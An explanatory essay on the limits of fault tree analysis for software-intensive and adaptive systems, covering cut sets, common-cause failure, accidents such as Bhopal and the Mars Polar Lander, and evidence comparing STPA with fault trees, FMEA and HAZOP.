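# Limits of fault tree analysis for complex, software-intensive and adaptive systems

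## What does a fault tree calculate, and what does it assume?

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how a particular accident could happen in an engineered system. The analyst starts with the accident, identifies what could directly cause it, then does the same for each cause, stopping at events simple enough to take as given, such as a valve sticking or a worker forgetting a step. The result is a branching diagram, which the analyst can also use to calculate the probability of the accident if the probability of each simple event is known. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that this method works for simple electromechanical machines but misses many accidents in systems that depend on software and human decisions.

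Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, and Boeing later adapted it for computers, according to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*. An early calculation for the Apollo programme gave so low a chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back that NASA avoided quantified risk until after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, according to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002). In the nuclear sector, by contrast, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale application of fault trees, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The study combined them with event trees, which start from an initial mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branch according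 to whether each safety system works. This way of estimating accident probabilities is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The nuclear industry adopted it after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) became the standard text on the method. Fault trees are now routine in nuclear power, aerospace, chemical plants and railways, and *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) reports their use in insurance too.

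### Events, gates and cut sets

The root of the tree is the top event, the unwanted outcome. Each tree has only one, so a system with several possible disasters needs a separate tree for each. The Minuteman analysis needed three trees, for inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and "fault launch".

The analyst works down from the top event in small steps, writing only the immediate causes under each event. Vesely and colleagues show why with a chain of units in which D should pass a signal to E. The immediate cause of "no signal to E" is "no output from D". That has two possible causes: D received an input and did not respond, or D received no input. An analyst who jumps to "no input to D" misses the case in which D is broken. The tree ends at basic events, which the analyst does not break down further.

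Gates connect the levels of the tree. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs. "Valve is closed" might sit above an OR gate, for example, because hardware failure, human error or testing could each cause it. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur. The loss of a plant's on-site direct-current power sits above an AND gate because it happens only if both diesel generators and the battery fail.

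A basic event can occur without any part breaking. In ordinary engineering usage, a component has failed when it does not do what its requirements specify. The *Fault Tree Handbook* uses "fault" more broadly, for any event that puts the system in an unwanted state at the wrong moment. In one of its examples, a drawbridge rises because the attendant gave an untimely command. The bridge responded correctly to the command, so it has not failed, but the event still belongs in the tree. The definition in the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* also mentions software errors.

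Once the tree is complete, the analyst looks for its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event: take one event away and the rest no longer suffice. Teikari gives the example of two pumps that fill a tank, either of which can do the job alone. Each pump has four ways to fail. Writing + for "or" and × for "and", the top event is

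(A1 + A2 + A3 + A4) × (B1 + B2 + B3 + B4)

Multiplying this out gives 16 pairs, from A1 × B1 to A4 × B4, and each pair is a minimal cut set. In larger trees, the same algebra also removes redundant combinations. If A alone is enough to cause the top event, "A and B" drops out of the list.

The probabilities follow from two rules. For an AND gate with two inputs,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

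and, if A and B are independent, so that one has no influence on the other,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

For an OR gate,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The analyst assumes independence when replacing the probability of B given A with the probability of B. The OR rule needs this assumption only to calculate its last term, which is usually tiny and which analysts often omit. Omitting it is safe because the sum of the remaining terms is never below the true probability, and the *Fault Tree Handbook* puts the error at about ten percent when each event has a probability under 0.1. Under the AND rule, however, multiplying the separate probabilities gives too low a figure if the failures tend to occur together. Analysts usually calculate the probability for a whole tree by multiplying within each minimal cut set and adding the results, so any mistake about independence within a cut set carries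 through to the probability of the top event.

The inputs come from records of how often components fail. For a standby part tested every T hours, the average probability that it is out of order is roughly λT/2, where λ is its failure rate per hour. A valve with a rate of 3 failures per million hours and a monthly test (every 720 hours) would therefore be out of order about 0.1 percent of the time. These figures are rough. The handbook says that "Extreme precision is not required (and is not believed!)", and an analyst mostly wants the right power of ten.

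### A tank with two relief valves

*Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop* (Thomas, 2015) includes a student exercise about a tank that can release a toxic chemical. The design comes from a real system that exploded. An operator opens a relief valve when the pressure gets too high, and there is a backup valve in case the first one does not open.

Take "tank bursts" as the top event, and suppose for illustration that each valve fails to open once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the pressure has risen and the valve has to open. Suppose too that the operator opens the backup whenever it is needed. The tree then has one AND gate, two basic events and a single minimal cut set, "primary fails to open, backup fails to open". If the two failures are independent,

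P(burst) = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or 1 in 1,000,000 demands. At ten demands a year, that means one burst in 100,000 years on average.

The assumption of a perfect operator matters a good deal here. A fuller tree would put an OR gate under "backup stays shut", with two inputs, that the valve sticks or that the operator does not open it. If the operator fails to open it 1 time in 100, also an invented figure, the backup stays shut with probability 0.001 + 0.01 − 0.00001 = 0.01099. The tank then bursts with probability 0.001 × 0.01099, or about 1 in 91,000 demands, which is about eleven times the first answer. The rest of the example assumes a perfect operator again.

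### Common-cause failure

The calculation so far doesn't account for both valves sticking for the same reason. If one technician services both and makes the same mistake twice, the second valve offers little protection. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The *Fault Tree Handbook* gives the examples of an operator who miscalibrates every sensor in a plant, and a steam line whose rupture disables all the instruments in a control panel. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, stress that such events can defeat redundancy, which is the reason for fitting a second valve. They trace the first guidance on modelling these failures to the Reactor Safety Study, so fault tree analysts have known about the problem for about half a century.

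The standard simple correction is the beta-factor model. It splits each valve's failure probability q into two parts. A fraction β comes from a cause that both valves share, and the remaining 1 − β belongs to each valve alone. The model assumes that when the shared cause occurs, every component in the group fails, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for engineering software, spells out. To put this into the tree, the analyst replaces each basic event with an OR gate over the component's own failure and the shared one, a step that PTC's *Common Cause Analysis* describes. With A and B for the valves' own failures and C for the shared cause, the tank bursts if

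(A or C) and (B or C)

which simplifies to

C or (A and B)

The shared cause is now a minimal cut set by itself. If a tenth of each valve's failures come from it, then β = 0.1 and

P(burst) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²
= 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)²
= 0.0001 + 0.00000081
= 0.00010081

This is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the first answer. More than 99 percent of it comes from the first term. Extra valves hardly help, as the same arithmetic shows for one, two and three of them.

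| Valves fitted | Bursts if failures are independent | Bursts if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The third row is partly an artefact, because the model leaves out any cause that disables two valves and spares the third. Nuclear analysts therefore mostly use finer models. In the alpha-factor model, one of the two most common, they count the failure events in a group of components that disabled exactly one component, exactly two, and so on, and divide each count by the total. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.1 percent of failure events in pairs of motor-driven pumps disabled both. Each of these events is a failure of both pumps, so they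 make up about 2 percent of each pump's failures. In the tank example, a β of that size would give roughly 1 in 45,000. The β of one tenth used above is therefore on the high side for pumps, though β varies a lot with the type of component and the cause.

Measuring that share is getting harder. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events in the US nuclear database for 1997 to 2001, and 13 for 2017 to 2020. The decline is presumably good for the plants, but it leaves analysts with little data, and Ma and colleagues suggest that analysts may need a new method.

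Without some correction of this kind, a result that assumes independence may be far below the true value if every minimal cut set has two or more members, as Vesely and colleagues warned in 1981. Where dependences matter, they considered such results fit for comparing designs but "not useful for absolute evaluations". The warning applies to the two-valve tank, whose only cut set in the first calculation had two members.

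### Two uses of a tree, and what they take for granted

An analyst can use a fault tree qualitatively, to find the combinations of failures that lead to an unwanted event, or quantitatively, to estimate the event's probability. The tank example gave both kinds of result. The qualitative result is that the tank bursts if both valves stick, which is true whatever the valves' failure rates are. Vesely and colleagues regard the tree as primarily a qualitative model, which an analyst may then quantify. Teikari describes an eight-step procedure in which the analyst can skip the two steps that deal with probabilities when the failure rates are unknown, as they usually are for software.

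A fault tree is useful even without probabilities. If a design rule forbids single points of failure, the analyst checks that no minimal cut set has only one member. An analyst can also label each component with its manufacturer, location and maintenance crew, then search for cut sets whose members all share a label. Those members may fail from a common cause.

Not every criticism of fault trees applies to both uses. If engineers cannot put a defensible probability on some event, they lose the calculated probability of system failure but can still use the list of event combinations that cause it. If the analyst never thought of a cause, both the list and the probability are wrong.

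An analyst who draws a tree and calculates from it relies on these assumptions:

- The top event is known. Somebody has to name the accident before the analysis can start, and name it at a workable level: too general and the tree becomes unmanageable, too specific and it covers too little.
- The analyst can list the causes. The *Fault Tree Handbook* does not promise a complete list, only the faults that the analyst finds most credible. Jackson and colleagues put the assumption behind classical PRA in similar terms: people can broadly identify and specify the ways of failing in advance.
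- Each event either happens or does not. A valve opens or stays shut. One that opens halfway needs an event of its own, or the analyst has to decide which of the two it counts as.
- The tree represents the dependences between events. Where it shows none, the events really are independent, or close enough for the purpose.
- Somebody can supply a probability for every basic event, from operating records, tests or expert judgement. Only the quantitative use needs this.
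- The system stays as it was when the analyst drew the tree. Vesely and colleagues treat a changed design as a new system, which needs an analysis of its own.

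## Which causes of accidents do fault trees miss, and can they be extended to cover them?

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) uses a series of accidents to argue that several of these assumptions no longer hold. She considers fault trees inadequate "if they focus on component failure", so part of her criticism may not apply to an analyst who also looks for other causes. Each of her points is therefore worth comparing with the best that such an analyst could do.

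### Safety devices that fail together

In December 1984 a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, which killed about 2,000 people by conservative estimates. Water had got into a storage tank and reacted with the chemical. The plant's several defences against such a release were all off, out of order or too weak.

Managers had turned off the refrigeration unit to save money, so the chemical was at nearly 20°C, although the limit was 5°C. They had then raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C to match. The scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping gas, and the flare tower, which should have burned it, were out of service. The water curtain, which should have knocked the gas out of the air, reached 40 to 50 feet, but the gas came out of a stack at 108 feet.

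Leveson thinks a probabilistic risk assessment would most likely have treated these conditions as independent and dismissed the combination as too unlikely to matter. This is a guess about what an analyst would have done, but an example with invented figures shows how large the error could be. Suppose four safety devices are each out of service 5 percent of the time. If they are independent, all four are out together 1 time in 160,000 (0.05⁴). Now suppose the plant spends a tenth of its time under severe cost-cutting, when each device is out of service half the time, and the devices always work otherwise. Each is still out 5 percent of the time overall, but all four are out together 1 time in 160 (0.1 × 0.5⁴).

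Leveson borrows the term "Titanic coincidence" for the mistake of treating problems with a shared cause as unrelated. The *Titanic* was going too fast, kept no proper watch for icebergs, carried too few lifeboats and had held no lifeboat drills. The belief that the ship could not sink probably contributed to all of these.

Fault tree analysts have common-cause models for this problem, and the cost-cutting example above is a crude one. It is less clear whether the standard models cover a cause like cost-cutting. A β estimated from operating records covers whatever made components fail together at the plants in those records, including any budget cuts. But it is an average, so it does not rise when one plant halves its maintenance and operating staff, as Bhopal's managers did. Analysts also usually apply these models to groups of similar components, such as a pair of pumps, whereas a refrigeration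 unit, a scrubber and a flare tower share little except a budget and the people who look after them.

An analyst could add "management cuts maintenance" to the tree as a shared cause. But it would be hard to estimate how likely the cuts are and how much less reliable they make each device, because there is nothing like the pump records to use. The added cause also wouldn't cover everything at Bhopal. The escaping gas was at nearly two and a half times the pressure the scrubber could handle, so the scrubber would have been inadequate even in working order.

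### Programs that share mistakes

Separate pieces of software can also fail together. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, in the hope that different programmers make different mistakes. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Students at two universities wrote the versions. After each version had passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random cases.

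Six versions never failed, and each of the others got more than 99 percent of the cases right. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. On two of those cases, eight versions failed. About half of the faults occurred in more than one version. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer when the computer rounds the numbers.

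The published counts also show that a second version helps, but far less than it would if versions failed independently. On average, a single version failed on about 700 of the million cases, and a pair failed together on about 13, compared with fewer than one under independence. Adding a second version therefore cut failures about 50-fold, rather than nearly 2,000-fold. The 13 shared failures are about 2 percent of the 700, much the same share as for the pumps in the previous section, so a common-cause correction of ordinary size would have accounted for an average pair.

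Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other programs. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a test of 20 programs whose faults overlapped less: under 12 percent of the 61 faults were correlated, and most of those were trivial. The only two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification, which separate programmers cannot protect against if they all work from the same document. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions cheap to write, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out.

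### Accidents in which the parts work as specified

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 as it came down to the planet. Leveson gives the sequence that investigators settled on:

1. The spacecraft unfolded its landing legs during the descent.
2. The movement produced spurious signals in the leg sensors, which was normal and expected.
3. The software treated these signals as a sign of touchdown, as its requirements specified.
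4. It shut down the descent engines too early, and the spacecraft crashed.

The legs and the software both met their requirements, so neither had failed. The fault was in the requirements, which did not state that the sensors could give false signals or that the software should ignore the sensors above 40 metres. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented it.

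A second accident involved a US Air Force system with the same valve arrangement as the tank in the previous section. The operator commanded the first valve to open. The indicator lights came on, but the valve stayed shut. The operator believed it had opened and did not open the backup, and the system exploded. Investigators found that the lights showed only that power had reached the valve, not that the valve had moved.

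Here a component did fail, since the first valve stuck. But the design flaw made the backup useless. With the earlier figures,

P(burst) = P(primary sticks) × P(backup stays shut, given that the primary sticks)
= 0.001 × 1
= 0.001

or 1 in 1,000 demands. That is a thousand times the original answer of 1 in 1,000,000, and the same as for a tank with one valve. At ten demands a year, the average time between bursts falls from 100,000 years to 100. According to Leveson, an extensive probabilistic risk assessment had correctly given a low probability for both valves sticking at once, and had ignored the wiring.

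The rules of fault trees allowed the wiring to be included. An analyst could put "operator does not open the backup" under the event "backup stays shut", and beneath it "lights show the primary as open when it is shut". The lander's loss also fits in a tree, with "engines stop early" above an AND gate whose inputs are "legs produce a false signal" and "software accepts touchdown signals at any height". The drawbridge example in the *Fault Tree Handbook* showed that a basic event does not have to be a failure. These two accidents therefore support a criticism of analysts who list only broken parts, which is how Leveson worded it.

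### Why software is different

A valve sticks because of dirt, corrosion or wear, and two identical valves may behave differently on the same day. Software does not wear out. Leveson describes it as the design of a machine without the physical machine, and a design does the same thing each time under the same conditions, so if it does something dangerous, the mistake was there from the beginning.

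Software can still have a measurable failure rate. The 27 programs in the missile experiment failed at rates from zero to about 1 in 100, which could be measured because their test cases varied at random. But such a rate applies only to a similar mix of cases. It also counts only departures from the requirements, and the lander's software met its requirements.

Many dangerous software errors seem to start in the requirements. Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Leveson reports that the safety-related errors came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. This is good evidence, though it comes from two spacecraft and from a late stage of testing, when programmers may already have caught many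 of the simple coding mistakes.

Software fault trees, which Leveson herself helped develop in the 1980s, are an attempt to apply the method to programs. The analyst picks a dangerous output and works backwards through the code, asking at each statement what would have to be true for the program to reach that output. For the lander, the output would be "engine shutdown above 40 metres". The program gives that command if it has registered a touchdown, and it registers a touchdown if the leg sensors send a signal. Neither step checks the height. The analyst would then have to ask whether the sensors could send a signal in flight.

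This analysis can show that a route to the dangerous output exists, or that the code rules it out. Unlike testing, it doesn't depend on someone happening to try the right input. But the analyst has to name the dangerous output first, and can't learn from the code that unfolding legs produce false signals, because that depends on how the legs behave.

In practice, analysts often leave software out of the fault tree or give it a single box marked "software failure" with nothing beneath it, as Thomas (2012) observes in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that no extension of the older methods to software has succeeded in practice, but she offers no survey to support the claim. Both advocate STPA, the rival method described in the next section.

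### Operators with the wrong picture

In 1995 an American Airlines jet was approaching Cali, Colombia, with clearance to fly via a radio beacon called Rozo. The chart marked the beacon "R", so the pilot typed R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R stood for another beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed.

An analyst can easily enter this in a fault tree as "pilot selects wrong beacon", but Leveson objects that such an entry explains very little. The chart and the computer had helped give the pilot a wrong process model, that is, a wrong idea of the state of the thing under control. The operator of the Air Force valves also had a wrong process model. Telling people to be more careful will not help much if they are acting sensibly on false information.

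Analysts can include human error in a fault tree by using human reliability analysis. They break a job into tasks, estimate the chance of an error in each, and adjust that estimate for conditions such as time pressure, training and the layout of the controls. For the two-valve tank, this would replace the invented 1 in 100 chance that the operator forgets with an estimate for a particular control room. If the analyst knows about the misleading lights, the method can also account for them by putting the chance that the operator leaves the backup shut close to 1.

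The weak point of human reliability analysis is its data. Thomas reports that Boeing was using simulators to find and quantify pilot errors in 1968, and found the work slow and painful. Serious errors are rare, so analysts still rely on simulators, where nobody's life is at stake, or on the judgement of experts, who tend to be overconfident and to disagree. Human reliability analysis adds a number, adjusted for working conditions, for errors that somebody has thought of, but it does not reveal that a light is wired to the wrong thing.

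### Systems that change

A fault tree describes a system as it was on the day of the analysis. Following the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, Leveson argues that organisations tend to drift towards higher risk because people in many departments keep saving a little time or money. Each decision can look reasonable to the person who makes it. She says the Bhopal plant had reached a state in which something else would have set off an accident if the water had not. A similar leak the year before fits her view, though a single plant can't show that disaster was inevitable.

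The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, is a more technical example. Operators were restarting a reactor by warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that had not reacted with the catalyst in earlier tests. But the catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests. This time the two reacted and gave off gas. A protection system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added more heat. Leveson notes that all the safety equipment worked as designed until the reactor burst.

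Dynamic fault trees can account for the order of events, which an ordinary AND gate ignores. Suppose a pump has a spare and a switch that starts the spare. If the switch breaks before the pump does, the spare never starts, but if it breaks once the spare is running, no harm is done. A dynamic tree has a gate for "A and then B", and others for spares that are less likely to break while idle. To calculate the probability of system failure, analysts typically model how the system moves from state to state instead of multiplying probabilities within cut sets.

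This improves the analysis of systems that switch between components, but it does little to account for drift. The analyst still chooses the gates and failure rates at the start, and drift then changes the system they describe, through changes such as a new catalyst, a higher alarm threshold or fewer staff. The analyst can redraw the tree after each change, but only if somebody recognises that the change matters. At Moerdijk nobody recognised that the new catalyst mattered, although it had already led to incidents at other Shell installations.

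### Is it enough that an analyst can add any event?

Most of these replies rest on the claim that a fault tree can represent almost anything, which is largely right. An analyst can include misleading lights, bad requirements and budget cuts. Feedback fits less well because a tree has no loops, and the analyst has to turn a gradual change into an event such as "catalyst has become reactive".

A fault tree includes only the causes its analyst thinks of. Thomas points out that the method has rules for combining events but little guidance for discovering them. He gives two examples from aviation, neither of them a subtle omission. A tree for a collision avoidance system included the case in which no alert appears, but not the case in which an alert appears and the controller doesn't see it. A tree for new airspace procedures included controllers checking the speed difference between two aircraft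 incorrectly, but not controllers failing to check it at all. The method also has no rule for when to stop tracing causes, and analysts often stop where the causes become complicated.

Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, describes successive versions of a well-known fault tree for a pressure vessel. The tree appeared in the *Fault Tree Handbook* of 1981 and was redone by Leveson in a 1995 book, by Kammen and Hassenzahl in 1999, and by Ladkin's own group in 2000. Ladkin considers his group's tree "more complete" than the others, though he is judging his own work and admits that almost anyone can improve a method on a single chosen example. The experts' trees differed even though the system was small and familiar. Ladkin explains that the traditional method has no check for completeness, so an analyst cannot tell whether anything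 is missing.

Ladkin's remedy is to derive the tree from a more systematic analysis. In *OHA of a Pressure Tank*, a later textbook chapter, he lists every object in the design and draws arrows to show what influences what. For example, more steam raises the pressure, and an open vent lowers it. He then removes the arrows one at a time to see whether the tank could burst. A computer opens one of the tank's two vents, and an operator opens the other when a warning light comes on. Ladkin concludes that no single break in this safety system is enough to cause an accident.

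By Ladkin's own description, however, one sensor sends the signal to both the computer and the warning light. If that sensor stays off when the pressure rises, neither vent opens. The procedure was careful and meant to be exhaustive, but it still missed this shared cause. Ladkin wrote out each step, so a reader can find the mistake, whereas a tree drawn from intuition offers much less to check. He agrees with Leveson that the existing methods, as engineers now use them, miss too much, but he would rather add checks of this kind to them than have engineers learn a whole new model of accidents.

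Even after an analyst has found a cause, it may be hard to give it a probability. Leveson says that nobody could have quantified the wiring error in the Air Force system, and that anyone who had noticed it should have fixed it instead. That is sensible advice for a known flaw, but an analyst could try to estimate how common unnoticed flaws are. If 1 system in 100 has misleading lights of this kind, the average chance of a burst is about 1 in 91,000 demands, the same as for an operator who forgets the backup 1 time in 100.

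The two risks are still different. The forgetful operator makes every tank somewhat more dangerous. With the wiring flaw, 99 tanks in 100 each burst once in 1,000,000 demands, and the other bursts once in 1,000. The owners can't identify that tank from the average, but they could by inspecting the wiring.

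## What does STPA do differently, and does it find more?

A fault tree can include almost any cause, but the method gives analysts little help in finding causes. Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in the early 2000s to help analysts find them. STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her general account of how accidents happen, which treats safety as a problem of controlling a system's behaviour and not only of preventing failures.

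### Safety as a control problem

The basic unit in STAMP is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process, such as a reactor or an aircraft. Feedback from the process updates the controller's process model, and the next command depends on that model. In software, the process model is a set of values stored in the program.

In STPA, a system is safe if its controllers keep it within certain constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A broken part can breach a constraint, but so can a command based on late feedback, or two controllers that give conflicting commands while every part works.

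A controller can itself be controlled by another controller. In Leveson's diagram of the Moerdijk chemical plant, the operators sit above the reactor's automation, Shell's managers above the operators, and the Dutch regulators above Shell. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. The feedback was poor at more than one level. The operators had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising, which helps to explain why they added heat. The regulators mostly checked that Shell had the right documents.

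### The four steps

The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) sets out the method:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as "aircraft are too close together", that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint: "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".
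2. Draw the control loops, with their commands and feedback.
3. Go through the commands and ask when each one could lead to a hazard. These cases are called unsafe control actions.
4. Ask why each unsafe control action might happen, and why a safe command might have no effect.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a command can be unsafe. The table illustrates them with the handbook's example, a computer that brakes an aircraft automatically, and with the backup valve on the tank from the earlier sections. The valve examples assume that the valve vents to the open air.

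| Problem with the command | Automatic aircraft brakes | Backup relief valve |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The computer does not brake on landing | The operator does not open the valve when the pressure is high and the primary valve is shut |
| Given in the wrong situation | The computer brakes during take-off | The operator opens the valve at normal pressure and releases the toxic chemical |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The computer brakes too long after touchdown | The operator opens the valve after the pressure has passed the tank's limit |
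| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The computer stops braking while the aircraft is still too fast | The operator closes the valve while the pressure is still high |

Leveson and Thomas say these categories are provably complete, and they count a command of the wrong strength or direction under "given in the wrong situation". An analysis that uses the categories can still miss hazards, because the analyst has to think of the situations. For example, the table includes "brakes during take-off" because somebody considered take-off.

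STPA can start earlier than a fault tree because it needs only one controller, one command and one process. Engineers can therefore use it to write requirements before they have a detailed design. The analyst also lists unsafe control actions regardless of any safeguards. For example, the list includes the braking computer not braking, even though the pilots can brake by hand, because in the worst case they won't.

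### The relief valves again

For the two-valve tank, the loss is death or injury, and one hazard is that the pressure exceeds what the tank can hold. In the control diagram, an operator can command either valve to open and gets feedback from indicator lights. The first unsafe control action in the table is that the operator does not open the backup valve when the pressure is high and the primary valve is shut.

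The analyst then asks why an operator would do that. One answer is that the operator believes the primary is open. That belief comes from the lights, so the analyst next finds out what the lights measure. In the Air Force system they measured only power at the valve, so the analyst adds a requirement that the feedback must come from a sensor on the valve's position.

Once someone has found this cause, a fault tree can record it too, as the previous section showed. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, accepts that much of an STPA could be written as a fault tree. She claims that STPA's advantage is in finding causes, because it gives the analyst a set of questions to work through.

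An analyst can ask the questions and still miss the flaw by drawing an arrow from the valve to the operator, labeling it "valve open" and never checking the wiring. The example also starts from a known accident, so it explains the method without showing that STPA would have found the flaw beforehand.

### Comparisons with fault trees

Leveson's 2004 report compares the two methods on TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them how to avoid it. MITRE, an American research organisation, had drawn a fault tree for the Federal Aviation Administration. It had nearly 300 boxes and covered one hazard, a near mid-air collision. Leveson considered it the best she had seen for a complex system that relies on software. She then ran STPA on the same system.

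She reports that STPA found more unsafe commands and explained them more fully, but she gives no count. MITRE's analysts also started from the wrong commands that each part of the system could give, so the difference came partly from where they stopped. They ended one branch at a pilot misled by the traffic display because they classed this as a human-factors problem. An analyst using STPA would go on to ask what information might be missing or wrong, and why, though MITRE's analysts could have asked the same questions within their fault tree.

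The tree also left out the cause of a real collision, over Lake Constance in 2002. TCAS and the air traffic controller gave a pilot conflicting instructions, and the pilot followed the controller's, which were wrong. STPA looks for this kind of conflict. But Leveson knew about the accident when she did her analysis, and she warns against making too much of this result.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) summarises a study in which Ishimatsu and colleagues compared STPA with the fault tree analysis that developers had used to certify the HTV, an uncrewed Japanese spacecraft that supplied the International Space Station. STPA identified all the causes in the fault tree analysis and added others, including problems in the software and in how the parts of the system fitted together. Fleming and colleagues applied STPA to new procedures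 for aircraft changing altitude over oceans, and identified 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analysis documents.

These studies all compare a new analysis with an old one. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, instead had people use the methods under similar conditions. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), applying a different method to each of three systems (train doors, anti-lock brakes and TCAS). In FMEA, an analyst takes each component in turn and asks how it could fail and what would follow. The students had two hours of training before each of the nine sessions, and their task was to list safety requirements for the software.

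| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The three figures add up to 100 percent, so the first column appears to be a share of everything the students wrote down, not of the requirements that the systems really needed. The STPA groups listed nearly twice as many requirements as the fault tree groups and took about a third longer, so they spent less time on each requirement. They may also have run short of time, since the sessions lasted two hours.

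This is the best evidence of the four that STPA helps people find more, but each method had only three sessions, all with novices. Listing software requirements suits STPA, and the types in the second column come partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also counted requirements without weighting them by importance.

### Comparisons with other methods

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car system that warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. People involved in developing STPA had run the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA, so an outside test was useful. One author had already applied STPA to the system, and another applied FMEA without having seen the results.

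The two methods did about equally well. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, in roughly the same time. Thirteen of the FMEA entries matched hazards on the STPA list and eight did not. Sulaman and colleagues count nine hazards that only STPA found, though their detailed table shows 11, because two of the STPA hazards each match a pair of FMEA entries. Both methods found software problems. STPA gave more detailed causes, but it missed a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which the FMEA analyst had given the joint highest risk score.

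Each method had one analyst, so the differences may come from the analysts rather than the methods. The counts also depend on what qualifies as a hazard. Many entries describe something like a missing signal, which Leveson and Thomas would class as a cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself.

The other comparison is with HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, which is common in the chemical industry. A HAZOP team reviews a plant's drawings and asks what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure departed from its intended value. Leveson considers a study by Jamal and colleagues (2022) the most scientific comparison of HAZOP with STPA. The study covers a carbon dioxide removal unit at a fertiliser plant.

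An experienced HAZOP team examined the unit before it went into service and produced 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out, partly because the design lacked a requirement to cut off a gas supply when another unit shut down. The HAZOP team had missed this requirement. A separate STPA team, using only general design information from before the plant started up, anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections the plant needed. Leveson reports that the STPA team had less than half the people and less than half the time of the HAZOP team, and knew less about the plant.

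The STPA team did not know about the fire, which is a clear improvement on the TCAS comparison. But the team did its work after the fire, on a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so on that fire STPA could only match HAZOP or beat it. A fairer test would also include plants where STPA came first and an accident followed. The STPA team could also ask questions about the design. The answers were limited to earlier material, but anyone who knew about the fire might have given an unintended hint when answering.

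### Does STPA find everything that the older methods find?

Leveson and Thomas write in their March 2018 handbook that in all the evaluations STPA found every cause that the traditional methods found, along with many more, and cost much less. They cite only presentations at STPA workshops. Evidence against parts of this claim had already been published. Three months earlier, Sulaman and colleagues had reported eight hazards that FMEA found and STPA did not. In the Stuttgart experiment, STPA had taken longer than either of the older methods.

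The claim that STPA finds things other methods miss has better support, but a second analysis often finds something new, whatever the method. Ladkin reports that in 2010 the computer scientist Daniel Jackson analysed an example from Leveson's work and found problems that STPA had not. Jackson used Alloy, a language for describing a design in logic so that a computer can search for cases that break its rules. A member of Ladkin's group then started on the same example with the object-by-object method from the previous section, and found further problems that Jackson seemed to have missed.

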